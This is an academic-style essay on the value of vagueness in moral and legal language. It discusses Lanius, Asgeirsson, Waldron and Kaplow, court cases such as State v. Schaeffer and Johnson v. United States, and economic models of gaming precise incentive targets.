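Experiments have tested one argument for the usefulness of vagueness, that vague words take less mental effort. Van Deemter and Matthew Green concluded in 2011 that their results did more to cast doubt on this claim than to confirm it. In their later experiments, published in 2019, people followed instructions with vague words faster and more reliably than instructions with exact ones. But the vague instructions could also avoid numbers and let people compare things instead of counting them. Someone who has to pick the box with "many" dots can glance at the boxes, while someone who has to pick the box with 39 may have to count. Lanius reports that Green and van Deemter could not rule out that such differences explained the benefit, and that they concluded that whether an expression is vague matters little in most situations.

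### Stability and adaptability

Two of the nine arguments matter most for moral words. The first, the argument from stability, goes back to the linguist Manfred Pinkal and holds that vague boundaries keep our judgements stable. If a doctor records Anna's height as 191.02 cm, the record will soon be wrong, because height varies slightly from day to day, whereas "Anna is tall" may stay true for decades. Lanius replies that this stability comes from the wide range of heights "tall" covers. "Between 180 and 200 cm" has sharp boundaries and will stay true about as long.

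"He is a cruel man" also remains true through many small changes in his behaviour, because there are so many ways of being cruel. A defender of vagueness could point out that a sharp boundary would let a trivial change turn a cruel man into one who is not. But verdicts near a blurred boundary aren't stable either, since the same person often answers inconsistently about doubtful cases. A sliding scale is better than a blurred line at treating nearly identical cases nearly identically. Moreso notes that in Spain a person who commits a crime on his eighteenth birthday faces an adult court, while someone a day younger goes before a juvenile one. Income tax can avoid such jumps, because a little more income means a little more tax. But a sliding scale works only where the law can measure a single quantity, and there is no such quantity for cruelty.

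The argument from adaptability starts from the fact that people have changed their minds about what is cruel or fair while keeping the words. In the version Lanius discusses, a community widens a word's application in small steps. For example, people might first call it cruel to flog a child until he bleeds, then to beat him hard, and eventually to smack him. Because the word has no sharp boundary, no single step seems to break the rules for using it.

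Supporters of this argument cite the linguist Renate Bartsch, but Lanius points out that Bartsch held the opposite view. As far as she knew, this gradual kind of vagueness plays no part in changes of meaning. She attributed those changes to the fact that a word can have several related senses and can depend on context for its standard. A metaphor can also become an ordinary sense if enough people repeat it. None of this requires borderline cases. Others base the argument on Waismann's open texture, which he distinguished from vagueness. Open texture explains only why new cases may lack an answer, not how people find a good one.

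Lanius's main complaint is that nobody has produced evidence that vagueness helps. But he supplies some himself in a tenth argument, the only one he accepts, which is that a speaker can exploit the sorites paradox to manipulate an audience. Opponents of "political correctness" ask whether a law against offensive speech restricts free speech, then whether a strict social rule does, then a taboo, then mere criticism, until their listeners feel that nobody may criticise them. This works because "restricts free speech" has no sharp boundary. Reformers should be able to use the same method, by asking anyone who condemns a hard beating about a slightly lighter one. So vagueness probably can help people to widen the use of a moral word. But the steps can just as easily lead past the right stopping place. A reformer who has talked people out of smacking could continue in the same way until they also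 condemn sending a child to bed early.

Égré, Spector and colleagues (2020) give a clearer counterexample, outside the nine arguments, in *On the Optimality of Vagueness*. They argue that "around" can be more informative than any exact interval. Suppose a witness thinks that about 70 people came to a meeting and that 60 or 80 is possible but unlikely. If she says "between 60 and 80", her listener has no reason to think 70 more likely than 61. If she says "around 70", he does not know how wide a margin she allows, so he has to consider several. Suppose he had no idea of the attendance beforehand and treats every whole-number margin from 0 to 10 as equally likely. Then 70 falls within all eleven margins, 75 within six and 80 within only one, so he will think 70 eleven times as likely as 80, which is much closer to what the witness believes.

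This passes Lanius's test, because the uncertain margin that makes "around" vague also carries the information. The witness could instead have given an exact probability for every number, but hardly anyone talks like that. Moral words can work similarly. When a friend says her father was cruel, we have more reason to think he did terrible things, though we can't rule out much. This benefit requires a speaker who knows the facts only roughly, or a listener who doesn't know them. Judges who have the full details of a punishment and must decide whether it is cruel are not in that position, so we can learn little from "around" about whether vagueness helps them.

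### Discretion in the courts

Lanius's nine arguments concern ordinary conversation. In an earlier paper, *Has Vagueness Really No Function in Law?*, Lanius defends two functions that Sorensen denies. Lawmakers can use vague words to avoid the work of deciding every question themselves, and to delegate power to the people who will handle the actual cases.

Sorensen and Lanius both discuss the desegregation of American schools. The Supreme Court ruled in 1954 that states could not run separate schools for black and white children, and in 1955 it ordered schools to integrate "with all deliberate speed". Sorensen thinks the phrase was useful only for its relative borderline cases, since later courts could find out more about each school. Lanius replies that relative borderline cases have answers, which the Supreme Court could in principle have worked out in advance. Lanius thinks the Court wanted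 to leave some questions really open so that judges could allow for unforeseen obstacles, and that only absolute borderline cases leave questions open in this way.

He also denies that judges have to be insincere. When a judge convicts a father of neglect, her verdict makes him guilty in law rather than just reporting a fact about him, and in a hard case it may add to the law itself. According to Lanius, Asgeirsson adds that in a borderline case the judge has to decide whether the father's conduct *should count* as neglect, rather than whether it does. She may well be better placed than the legislators to answer this, because she has the details in front of her and they would have had to imagine them.

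Soames argued, roughly, that this defence works only if borderline cases have no answer. In his example, an ordinance bans vehicles from a park and a boy brings a skateboard. A judge should let him in if the council wanted to reduce pollution, and keep him out if it wanted to prevent collisions. But if "vehicle" has an exact boundary that nobody can know, Soames thinks she would have to treat skateboards as probably vehicles whatever the council wanted, because they are more like cars than like things that are clearly not vehicles. Silk (2019), in *Theories of Vagueness and Theories of Law*, replies that on this theory the boundary depends on how people use the word, which may include their purposes in using it. The council's aim would then be evidence about where the boundary lies. If so, even someone who shares Sorensen's theory of vagueness can accept that vague laws usefully delegate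 hard cases.

Lanius's later test raises a harder problem for the claim about delegation. The Court could have delegated power without relying on borderline cases by ordering schools to integrate "by a date that the local federal court sets". That order would have given the judges no guidance, whereas "all deliberate speed" at least ruled out a delay of fifty years. But the Court could also have set a latest date and let judges choose any earlier one. The vague phrase let the Court avoid picking a latest date when it had little basis for doing so. The claim that vagueness makes decisions easier to reach therefore passes the test more easily than the claim that it is useful for delegating power.

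But many Southern school boards used the phrase to put off integration for years. Lanius suggests that under an order with no real borderline cases, reluctant schools might have integrated as slowly as the order allowed. That is plausible, but many of them would still have integrated sooner under a firm five-year limit. Lanius seems to have since become more sceptical about the value of vagueness. A note in *What Is the Value of Vagueness?* cites his 2019 book for a general argument that vagueness is unlikely to play any strategic role in communication.

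### Asgeirsson on many-sided words

Asgeirsson holds that vagueness in law is sometimes good but that people should not overestimate its value. He thinks Waldron and the legal philosopher Timothy Endicott attribute to vagueness benefits that come from a closely related property, which he calls "incommensurate multidimensionality". A word like "harm" has this property because it has several dimensions and there is no fixed way to weigh them against each other.

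Moreso sets out the argument that Asgeirsson attacks:

1. It is good to apply the law flexibly, with attention to the details of each case.
2. Vague law is a necessary means to this.
3. Value passes from ends to means.
4. So vagueness in law is sometimes valuable.

Asgeirsson accepts the first and third lines and rejects the second. A court can fit its decision to a particular family because "neglect" requires it to weigh the child's age, the danger, the parents' circumstances and much else, without a formula for trading them off. Such a word is bound to have borderline cases, since these considerations will sometimes conflict and only a formula could settle which prevails. The borderline cases are a consequence of the word's useful property, but they do not themselves help the court attend to the family, and the value of a property does not transfer to its consequences.

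Asgeirsson's distinction is worth keeping because words like "tall" and "noonish" have borderline cases but no features to weigh against each other, and these borderline cases do not make anyone's decisions more sensitive to detail. The disagreement may look verbal because the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science treats how to weigh a word's features against each other as part of vagueness, and some philosophers have long spoken of "combination vagueness". Asgeirsson agrees that vagueness in this broad sense is valuable.

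Moreso answers Asgeirsson with an imaginary world borrowed from H. L. A. Hart, in which there are only finitely many features and lawmakers know every way these can combine, so they could write a rule for every case in advance. If that world would be better than ours, many-sided words are a remedy for human ignorance, and their vagueness is just part of the problem. Moreso thinks it would be worse, because people would apply rules mechanically and never deliberate, and he agrees with Waldron that deliberating is part of human dignity. He says only that this may restore some value to vagueness, and admits that it does not defeat Asgeirsson's argument. His caution seems right, since people deliberate because they have considerations to weigh, and they have these even in many cases that turn out to be clear.

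It may not matter much to someone drafting a law that vagueness is only a by-product. To remove every borderline case of "neglect", she would have to fix how much each factor counts against the others, and the courts would lose their flexibility. She therefore has a good reason to tolerate the vagueness even if it has no value of its own. She has much less reason to tolerate it in "child", where an age limit removes nearly all the doubt with little loss.

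### "Cruel" and "fair", property by property

Lanius often tests a word by imagining a precise counterpart, such as "blue\*", which covers a definite range of wavelengths. Suppose that "cruel\*" agrees with "cruel" in every clear case, and that a list everyone knows classifies each doubtful case people have thought of as cruel\* or not. Moreso describes a clear case of cruelty in which the Romans sewed a man who had killed his father into a leather sack with a cock, a dog, a snake and a monkey, and drowned him. Moreso's doubtful case is a modern proposal to keep prisoners in a drug-induced coma for years. Its proponent thought this humane, since unconscious people can't assault each other and don't suffer from overcrowding. Moreso thinks it cruel because it cuts people off from one another.

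"Cruel\*" would keep most of what makes "cruel" useful. It would be just as general, so a constitution could still use it to forbid the sack and thousands of other punishments without naming them. People could still use it to condemn what they describe and to compare punishments. Spain's Constitutional Court held that 15 days of solitary confinement is not inhuman or degrading, and anyone who accepts this has to say the same of ten days, whether or not 15 was a borderline case. The list would omit cases that nobody had imagined, so "cruel\*" would have open texture too.

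The main loss would be in how people decide. To judge the coma, someone now has to weigh the absence of pain against the loss of years among other people. With "cruel\*", whoever wrote the list has already done the weighing, and everyone else can look up the answer. Their verdicts may be more consistent, but they can no longer respond to a detail that the list omits. This is the loss of many-sidedness, as Asgeirsson would predict. The borderline cases themselves contribute less, though they spare the drafters of a constitution the work of writing the list and may leave judges a choice in cases that aren't clear.

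"Fair" depends more on context, since a fair trial, a fair fight and a fair share have to meet quite different standards. Each standard could in principle be exact, so this flexibility does not come from vagueness. The word's power to unite people with rival conceptions of justice does not come from vagueness either. The tolerance that "fair" allows is a better candidate, though most of its benefit comes from the width of the range that counts as fair. If two children divide a cake and one gets 49% of it, both can call the division fair and avoid a quarrel. A rule that any share between 45% and 55% is fair would prevent quarrels equally well, except when a share falls just outside the range, such as 44.9%.

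Borderline cases of "fair" may not leave officials a choice. Moreso describes a doctrine, which Spanish lawyers took from German public law, that an indeterminate legal concept still has a single right application in each case. Spain's Supreme Court reasoned that two different fines cannot be equally fair for the same offence. Under this doctrine, a court may correct an official who picks the wrong fine, even though the law gave no figure. Someone who accepts the doctrine can still value "fair" for making officials weigh several considerations, but not for giving them discretion in cases that have no right answer.

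### Queloz on what concepts are for

A different approach is to ask what people need a concept for and how exact it must be to meet that need. In *The Ethics of Conceptualization*, Queloz proposes that we step back from our concepts, look at them roughly as an ethnographer would, and ask which of our needs they serve. He rejects the traditional idea that a concept gets its authority from timeless rational foundations or from inherent virtues such as precision and consistency. He argues that a vague or superficial concept, or a set of conflicting concepts, is sometimes just what we need, and he distinguishes helpful clarification from "tidy-mindedness", which hinders us. Carnap also matched exactness to purpose, but he counted exactness as a merit in any explication, whereas Queloz thinks it can be a fault.

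Queloz focuses mainly on "thick" concepts, such as disloyalty and cowardice, which both describe and evaluate. These tie facts closely to reasons for action. If observation settles whether someone is disloyal, and everyone has to accept what follows from being disloyal, people who use the concept have no room for reasonable disagreement. The novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch called this "the siege of the individual by concepts". Queloz observes that authoritarian governments are tempted to spread concepts of legitimacy that leave citizens no reasonable conclusion except that their government is legitimate.

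This suggests a need that borderline cases could meet, since they let a citizen dispute whether "disloyal" applies to her. They would pass Lanius's test here, because the doubt itself makes the dispute possible. But she benefits only in doubtful cases, and vagueness also gives the government latitude, because officials can stretch a vague word to cover people they dislike.

Judging concepts by needs raises more general difficulties. With enough ingenuity, one can find a need served by the vagueness of almost any familiar word, so we still have to ask Lanius's question about which property of the word makes it useful. A concept can also be useful for a bad reason. A concept of cruelty that left out animals might suit a society that depends on factory farming, but this would not show that its treatment of animals is not cruel. People's needs also conflict. A prosecutor needs "neglect" to cover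 conduct nobody foresaw, while a parent needs to know in advance what will count as neglect. We have to decide whose need matters more before we can use needs to decide how exact the word should be.

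## Rules and standards in law

Legislators face this conflict between the prosecutor and the parent whenever they create an offence. They can write a rule, such as "no faster than 50 km/h", which fixes most of its content before anyone acts. Or they can write a standard, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", which leaves most of its content for drivers, police and courts to settle as they apply it. Most moral words work like standards. Lawyers have compared the two forms for centuries and, unlike philosophers, have court records of how each has worked in practice.

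### Vehicles in the park

Soames's ordinance against vehicles in a park is a version of an example H. L. A. Hart gave in 1958. Such a law plainly forbids cars, but Hart asked whether it also forbids bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes, which share some features with a car and lack others. In a passage that Zeifert quotes, Hart says that general words need "a core of settled meaning" if people are to communicate at all, but will also have "a penumbra of debatable cases". One of his aims was to undermine legal formalism, the view that judges can deduce the answer to every case from the rules. Judges can't deduce the answers to cases in the penumbra, so they have to choose how to decide them.

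The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller replied in the same year that even the core is less settled than it looks. Suppose some patriots want to mount a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. A truck is clearly a vehicle, yet it is not obvious that the law forbids the memorial. Fuller concluded that nobody can apply a rule without asking what it is for. Hart's defenders can answer that the word "vehicle" still plainly covers the truck, and that the doubt is about whether a court should follow the word. On either view, someone who wants to drive an ordinary car across the grass knows that the rule forbids it.

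In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart called this feature of rules "open texture" and cited Waismann for the idea. But bicycles are ordinary borderline cases, unlike Waismann's gigantic cat, because anyone drafting the law could have thought of them and removed the doubt by adding a clause. In *Closing In on Open Texture*, Thornton (2023) concludes that Hart and Waismann were writing about different phenomena, and blames the translation for the confusion. The English phrase dropped the word "concepts" from Waismann's original German, which made it easy to speak of the open texture of other things, such as law.

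Zeifert thinks the difference is only one of degree. Waismann needed bizarre cases because a verificationist could handle an ordinary case by describing it in more detail, whereas a bicycle is enough to raise a problem for a formalist. Zeifert also sees no natural line between cases a drafter failed to foresee and cases nobody could have foreseen. Thornton seems right about the bicycle, but the park law also has open texture in Waismann's sense, since hardly anyone in 1958 was thinking about delivery drones.

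Hart argued that law has open texture not only because lawmakers can't foresee every case but also because they haven't fully decided what they want, a reason with no counterpart in Waismann's argument. A council that bans cars has chosen quiet over the convenience of motorists. When a child turns up with an electric toy car, the council has to decide for the first time how much quiet it will give up for children's pleasure. That is a choice between two things that matter, whereas people could settle what to call Waismann's cat without giving up anything they care about. Hart thought that lawmakers who tried to settle all such questions in advance would settle some of them blindly.

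### The cost of deciding in advance

In the economic analysis of Kaplow's (1992) *Rules Versus Standards*, the content of a rule is settled before people act, and the content of a standard afterwards. Rules usually cost more to create, because lawmakers have to investigate the matter and decide what to require. Standards usually cost more to use, because each person who wants to obey one, and each court that applies it, has to work out what it requires.

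Suppose a council wants to keep dangerous machines out of its park. A rule that lists the permitted machines, with maximum weights and speeds, takes 100 units of work to write and 1 unit to apply in each case. A standard, "no machine that endangers other visitors", takes 20 units to write and 5 to apply in each case. For *n* cases, the rule takes 100 + *n* units and the standard takes 20 + 5*n*, so the totals are equal at 20 cases.

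Both forms also produce errors. The rule may exclude a harmless mobility scooter and admit a cargo bike ridden much too fast. Suppose such errors add an average of 5 per case to the cost of the rule. Under the standard, wardens and visitors will sometimes misjudge what is dangerous, which adds 2 per case. The rule now costs 100 + 6*n* and the standard 20 + 7*n*, so the break-even point moves to 80 cases.

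| Number of cases | Rule | Standard | Rule, with errors | Standard, with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 110 | 70 | 160 | 90 |
| 20 | 120 | 120 | 220 | 160 |
| 80 | 180 | 420 | 580 | 580 |
| 200 | 300 | 1,020 | 1,300 | 1,420 |

So a rule is worth writing when a decision comes up often enough to justify the work, and a standard is better for rarer decisions. But how well the rule fits matters as much as how often people use it. The errors cut the rule's advantage from 4 units per case to 1. If the misfit had cost 6 instead of 5, the rule would have had no advantage, and the standard would have been cheaper however many cases arose. The rule also has to last, because the council would never recover the cost of writing its list if new inventions forced a rewrite after every 60 cases.

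A "case" here is any occasion when someone has to work out what the law requires, and few cases reach a court. Drivers do this with speed limits millions of times a day, which is a good reason to put numbers on signs. Courts also apply the law of negligence very often, but accidents vary so much that any particular kind is rare, and a separate rule for each kind would not be worth writing. Like accidents, cruelty is common but takes many forms.

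Kaplow distinguishes when a law gets its content from how detailed it is. The council's list fits its purpose badly because it is too simple. A longer list could exempt mobility scooters, though it would take more work to write and read. The familiar complaint that rules are crude therefore applies only to simple rules. A standard saves work by postponing a decision that may never be needed, and that saving does not depend on borderline cases.

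Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to follow a rule whose requirements they can easily find out than a standard whose content a court supplies only after they act. Under a standard, the court may decide the cargo bike case correctly, but its decision comes too late to prevent the injury.

### How a standard guides people

This last argument assumes that standards give people little guidance when they act. Waldron (2011), in *Vagueness and the Guidance of Action*, argues that standards do guide people, though differently from rules. His main example is a speeding law that the Supreme Court of Ohio upheld in 1917.

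In *State v. Schaeffer* (Wanamaker, 1917), the prosecution alleged that on an August afternoon in 1915, E. E. Schaeffer drove a touring car at 25 to 30 miles an hour down the left side of a main street in Fairport, a village of about 3,000 people. He could see children playing in the road, and he ran over and killed one of them, a boy not yet three years old. Schaeffer said he had been driving at eight miles an hour and did not know he had hit anyone.

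Under Ohio law, the driver was guilty of manslaughter if he had caused the death by an unlawful act. The prosecutors relied on a statute against driving at a speed "greater than is reasonable or proper", given the width, traffic and use of the road. The defence objected that neither a driver nor a jury could know what these words forbade.

Wanamaker answered that a speed safe in one place is dangerous in another, and that in some places even six or eight miles an hour is dangerous. A fixed limit that guarded against every danger would therefore have to be absurdly low. He accepted that different juries might reach different verdicts on the same facts. But juries already have to decide what counts as a "reasonable" doubt, and whether a man who killed in self-defence had "reasonable" grounds for fear, and nobody proposes to abolish juries because they might disagree on such questions.

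On Waldron's account, a standard directs people to use practical reasoning to work out what is appropriate in the circumstances. A driver following a posted limit only has to check the speedometer against it. Under a standard, Schaeffer had to notice the children, consider how suddenly a small child might run out, and slow down enough to stop in time. Waldron thinks such a standard respects people's dignity and capacity for agency as much as a rule does.

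This defence doesn't depend on borderline cases either. Waldron (2016), in *Clarity, Thoughtfulness, and the Rule of Law*, accepts that the indeterminacy of words like "reasonable" and "excessive" is not vagueness in the philosophers' sense. His argument relies on such words calling for an evaluation, which a driver has to make even where the answer is obvious, as it was in Fairport.

Waldron's account of what the statute required of Schaeffer is convincing. A 25-mile-an-hour limit might have made things worse, if he had taken it as permission to pass the children at 24. But Wanamaker's argument against fixed limits proves less than he thought, because Ohio already had some. Another section of its code banned driving faster than eight miles an hour in the built-up parts of a town, 15 in its other parts and 20 in the country. According to the prosecution's evidence, Schaeffer had broken that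 section too. The prosecutors dropped that charge only because the trial judge made them choose, and Wanamaker held that the judge was wrong to do so. A fixed maximum can prohibit the highest speeds, while a standard covers lower speeds that are still too fast for the conditions.

Ohio took some time to settle how to combine rules and standards. In 1929 its Supreme Court held in *Eshner v. City of Lakewood* that a city's flat limit of 25 miles an hour conflicted with the state's standard, because the limit applied however wide or empty the road was. In 2017 the Ohio Revised Code's *Section 4511.21 Speed limits* still required a "reasonable or proper" speed, but it also gave speeds that are "prima-facie lawful", meaning lawful unless the circumstances show otherwise.

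Waldron adds that a standard works better the more reason there is to expect the people who apply it to judge alike. For a driving standard, these people are the driver, who applies it to herself on the road, and the officer or judge who applies it to her afterwards. In the Fairport case there is good reason to expect them to agree, since hardly anyone would think it reasonable to drive past a crowd of small children at 25 miles an hour on the wrong side of the street.

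### The case for rules

Montana had a statute that used much the same words as Ohio's but set no numerical speed limit for cars in daylight. Early one Sunday in March 1996, Rudy Stanko drove a nearly new sports car at 85 miles an hour along a rural highway. The road was dry and almost empty, but it was narrow and hilly, with no shoulders. A patrolman followed him for eight miles and gave him a ticket. At the trial, the patrolman said that 85 was unreasonable but did not say what speed would have been reasonable.

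Trieweiler (1998), in *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko*, quotes an exchange between a judge and the state's attorney general, who was defending the statute. The judge asked how fast a person could drive on a clear day, in a new car, on a dry road with little traffic, and be sure of obeying the law. The attorney general replied that it would depend on where the driver was and ultimately on an officer's discretion. About 190 officers were on the road, and none had guidelines on what speed was illegal. "So I just don't know?" the judge asked. The attorney general agreed that the judge didn't know, but said that the statute gave him a lot of good guidance.

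The court struck down the part of the statute that dealt with speed alone. *Montana looks for a quick solution on speed limits* (Truck News) reported that the vote was four to three and that no other state lacked a numerical daytime limit for cars. Regnier, dissenting in *State v. Stanko*, thought the court should have considered whether the law was reasonably clear about the conduct in question. That question would have been harder to answer than in Fairport, because sensible people could disagree about driving 85 miles an hour on that road.

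Trieweiler complained in particular that the statute required drivers to consider traffic, brakes, weight, road width, surface and visibility without specifying how much each counted. Asgeirsson values this property in words like "neglect", but it also prevents drivers from working out beforehand when the details will add up to a crime. Anyone who praises many-sided words for their flexibility has to accept this drawback, which mostly affects people who are trying to obey the law.

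Montana soon adopted fixed limits, with a maximum of 75 miles an hour on interstate highways, according to Deseret News' *Sky no longer the limit on Montanabahn*. The state's traffic safety chief says in the article that the old law had been like an invitation to come and find out how fast a car could go. Crashes on Montana's roads killed 265 people in 1997, the most since the early 1980s. One year of deaths is weak evidence about speed limits, but drivers who took "reasonable" to mean "unlimited" were not getting the guidance that Waldron describes.

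Trieweiler's decision applies the void-for-vagueness doctrine, which is mainly meant to ensure that people have fair notice of what the law forbids and that officials can't enforce it however they like. The Supreme Court gave an early statement of the fair-notice concern in *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926), a case about an Oklahoma law that required contractors to pay at least the "current rate" of wages in the locality. Employers in the same area paid different wages, and the law did not say which rate was current or how far the locality extended. The Court held that a law is too vague if people "of common intelligence must necessarily guess at its meaning" (Dynia 2009, First Amendment Encyclopedia).

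Dynia explains that the Court later put more weight on enforcement. A 1999 case concerned a Chicago law that let police officers order a group to move on if its members were loitering, meaning that they stayed somewhere "for no apparent purpose", and if an officer reasonably believed that one of them belonged to a gang. Justice John Paul Stevens was most troubled by how much discretion this gave the officers. More precise wording limits officials only if it specifies the conduct that they may punish. A law that said "leave whenever an officer tells you to" would be much clearer, but it would give the officers even more power.

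There is also a broader political argument for rules. Raban (2010), in *The Fallacy of Legal Certainty*, describes the economist Friedrich Hayek's version, in which laws are facts that people use to make plans. If people know when the state will use force against them, they can avoid it and otherwise live as they please. Hayek thought vague formulas such as "fair" and "reasonable" had steadily eroded this freedom.

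Antonin Scalia, later the author of the Supreme Court's main recent decision on vagueness, made a related case in *The Rule of Law as a Law of Rules* (1989). He wrote that justice requires people to have some means of knowing what the law prescribes, but he was at least as concerned with judges. A judge who announces a general rule in one case has to follow it in the next, even if she dislikes the result. A clear rule also gives her a justification to point to when she has to decide in favour of someone the public hates. Scalia admitted that judges would always have to weigh the circumstances in some cases, and asked only that they avoid it where they could. His argument about judges does not depend on what drivers know, so it is unaffected if Waldron is right that standards guide people well.

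Raban objects that the argument from predictability confuses lawyers' ability to predict how a court will apply a rule with other people's ability to predict what will happen to them. In his example, a contractor agreed to replace the cover of a steam turbine and to pay for any injury to property that the work caused. A piece of metal fell and damaged the turbine itself. The contractor wanted to show that both sides had understood the promise to cover only the property of third parties. Under the traditional rule, a court would not have heard this evidence, because the clause was clear. In 1968 California's Supreme Court admitted it under a vaguer test, which allows such evidence if the words could reasonably have the meaning that a party claims. If both sides shared that understanding, the clear rule would have defeated the expectations of both.

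Some courts answer that businesses need to know that judges will enforce what they wrote, especially insurers, who base their prices on it. Raban is most persuasive about people who act on shared customs and seldom read the text. People do this in much of ordinary life, which helps explain how they can follow a norm like "play fair" without a definition. Custom would not have helped Stanko, because Montana had no settled custom about how fast to drive across it.

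Scalia's decision on vagueness came in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Johnson v. United States* (2015). Federal law generally allowed up to ten years in prison for a felon who illegally possessed a gun, but required at least 15 if he had three earlier convictions for violent felonies or serious drug offences. Violent felonies included burglary, arson, extortion, crimes that use explosives and, in a final clause, any other crime that involves "a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". Samuel Johnson received 15 years partly because of an earlier conviction for possessing a short-barrelled shotgun.

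To apply the final clause, judges had to ignore what the offender had actually done, imagine the "ordinary case" of his crime, and decide whether that case was risky enough. Scalia asked whether someone who tampers with a witness ordinarily offers a bribe or makes a threat. The U.S. Supreme Court tried to explain the clause in four cases, but lower courts still could not apply it consistently, and in the fifth case the Court struck it down.

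The Court left in place dozens of laws that use imprecise phrases like "substantial risk", because judges generally apply those phrases to what a person did on a particular occasion. This limit on the ruling makes sense. The main reason to let a judge decide afterwards is that she will know the facts by then, and the final clause required her to disregard them.

The government had argued that some crimes are clearly dangerous, so the clause had what Hart would have called a settled core. Scalia replied that clear cases are not enough, since the Court had once struck down a ban on "unjust or unreasonable" grocery prices even though a thousand dollars for a pound of sugar would surely have been unreasonable. In *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018), Justice Kagan applied *Johnson*'s reasoning to a similar clause in immigration law.

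U.S. Supreme Court Justice Clarence Thomas agreed that Johnson should not have received the longer sentence, but he doubted that the Constitution lets courts strike down laws for vagueness at all. In his dissent in the 2018 case, he wrote that judges had claimed this power only since about 1900. Before then, they read unclear criminal laws narrowly, in favour of the accused, and could take this very far. Dynia repeats a story from the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone about a man who escaped punishment under a law against "stealing horses" because he had stolen only one. Narrow reading protects people in doubtful cases without cancelling the whole law. But it works only if judges recognise which cases are doubtful, and Thomas noted that many states have abolished it by statute.

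### Careless driving and the alcohol limit

Trieweiler accepted standards for some driving offences, writing that Montana could still charge people who endangered others with careless or reckless driving. The legal philosopher Timothy Endicott contrasts careless driving with driving over a blood-alcohol limit to show that the law needs both standards and precise rules.

A numerical limit makes sense for drink-driving. A single quantity accounts for much of the danger, and a machine can measure it. The police have to make the decision often, and a reading leaves less room for an officer's opinion of the driver. In 1967 Britain set the limit at 80 milligrams of alcohol in 100 millilitres of blood. The limit doesn't fit everyone, since some people drive worse at 75 than others do at 85. But a court that had to decide whether each driver was too drunk to drive would also make mistakes, and would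 take much longer.

However, an exact limit does not give drinkers exact guidance, because they cannot feel whether they have 79 or 81 milligrams of alcohol in their blood. A sensible person therefore stops after one glass or takes a taxi. The number mainly helps the police and the courts, who can rely on instruments. Raban's distinction between the two kinds of prediction also applies here, but the driver's uncertainty is probably useful because it discourages drinking right up to the limit.

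No such number defines careless driving, which can mean reading a message, following a lorry too closely or turning round to scold a child. A list of forbidden acts would miss some careless ones and forbid some harmless ones, such as looking at a map in stationary traffic. Parliament could forbid the most common acts by name, as it has done with hand-held phones, but it would still need a general offence for the rest. Waldron's condition also holds fairly well, since drivers and magistrates have learned to drive on the same roads. Someone who drifts across a lane while typing hardly needs a definition to know that he is being careless.

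Rules and standards can both be arbitrary. A person drives no differently at 81 milligrams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood than at 80, and Scotland lowered its limit from 80 to 50 in 2014. Under a standard such as careless driving, two magistrates may treat similar drivers differently, and it is harder to show that either has made a mistake. Lawmakers have to choose between an arbitrary limit that everyone can see and inconsistent judgements that are harder to detect. The limit is usually the better choice where the penalty is severe or people distrust the officials.

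"Cruel" and "fair" are more like "careless" than like the alcohol limit, because no single quantity determines whether they apply. But a norm against cruelty need not always use the word "cruel". A school protects its pupils better by forbidding teachers to hit them at all than by forbidding cruel hitting, because hitting is easy to recognise, while teachers and parents may disagree about when it is cruel. The school can still forbid cruelty in general, which will cover a teacher who never hits anyone but mocks the same pupil every morning.

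## Whether people exploit precise targets more than vague ones

A spiteful teacher who knows that the school forbids only hitting can switch to mockery. Many people think exact norms in general have this weakness, because anyone who knows precisely what will count can satisfy the wording and defeat the purpose. Economists call this gaming, and *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) gives examples. *U.S. News & World Report* ranks American law schools by a published formula, which in 2013 gave 40% of the weight to reputation, 25% to selectivity, 20% to graduates' jobs and 15% to resources. Some schools cut their full-time intake to raise their students' median test score, and some invented jobs for their graduates so that more would count as employed. Public report cards on American hospitals gave hospitals a reason to avoid the sickest patients.

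These cases show that people game exact targets, but not that they would behave better under vague ones, which are also open to abuse.

One old remedy is to not tell people exactly what will be assessed. Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service have to study all of a subject if they do not know which part the examiners will test. In 2004 Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood proposed making the assessment of English hospitals more random for much the same reason.

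### Hidden weights

Ederer and colleagues work out when this remedy is worth using. Suppose a head teacher wants a class to learn both reading and arithmetic. The class teacher finds one of them easier to teach, and only she knows which. A unit of effort on the harder subject is λ times as burdensome to her as a unit on the easier one, and her total burden is ½(*e* + λ*h*)², where *e* is her effort on the easier subject and *h* her effort on the harder. The head cannot observe effort, only test results, which depend partly on luck. He pays a salary plus a bonus for the results in each subject. When *h* is the smaller effort, he values the teaching at (δ*h* + *e*)/(δ + 1), so if δ is large, neglecting one subject does a lot of damage.

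If he publishes an equal bonus for both subjects, she puts all her effort into the easier one. She would be willing to divide her effort evenly only if he rewarded her harder subject exactly λ times as much, and he doesn't know which subject that is. If he wrote two contracts, one favouring each subject, and let her choose, she would choose the one that favours her easier subject and teach nothing else. Ederer and colleagues prove that when bonuses rise in proportion to results, no menu of published contracts gets both kinds of teacher to work at both subjects.

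Now suppose he announces two formulas, one of which rewards reading more highly and the other arithmetic. A coin toss decides which applies, and she learns the outcome only after she has done the work. If she taught only reading, she would do badly whenever the coin favoured arithmetic. If she is risk-averse, meaning that she would accept a lower average income for a steadier one, she insures herself by teaching both. In the simplest version the coin picks one subject and only that subject earns a bonus, at rate β. As long as she works at both, the gap between her efforts is

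*e* − *h* = ln λ / (*r*β),

where *r* measures her aversion to risk. The gap shrinks as she becomes more cautious, as the bonus grows, or as the subjects become more equal in difficulty.

Take λ = 1.25, δ = 3 and a secret bonus of β = 1, and set the published bonus so that her total cost of effort is the same in every row. The model then gives these results:

| Bonus scheme | Effort on easier subject | Effort on harder subject | Value to the school, before pay |
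|---|---|---|---|
| Published, equal weights | 0.44 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Secret, *r* = 1 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Secret, *r* = 4 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.19 |

The school has to pay for this, because a risk-averse teacher wants more money to accept a less certain bonus. If *r* = 4 and luck adds an independent variance of 0.02 to each test result, compensating her for risk costs 0.042 under the secret scheme and 0.016 under the published one. Most of the difference arises because a larger bonus depends on luck in a single test under the secret scheme. The coin toss itself adds little, since a teacher who has nearly balanced her efforts can expect almost the same bonus whichever way it lands.

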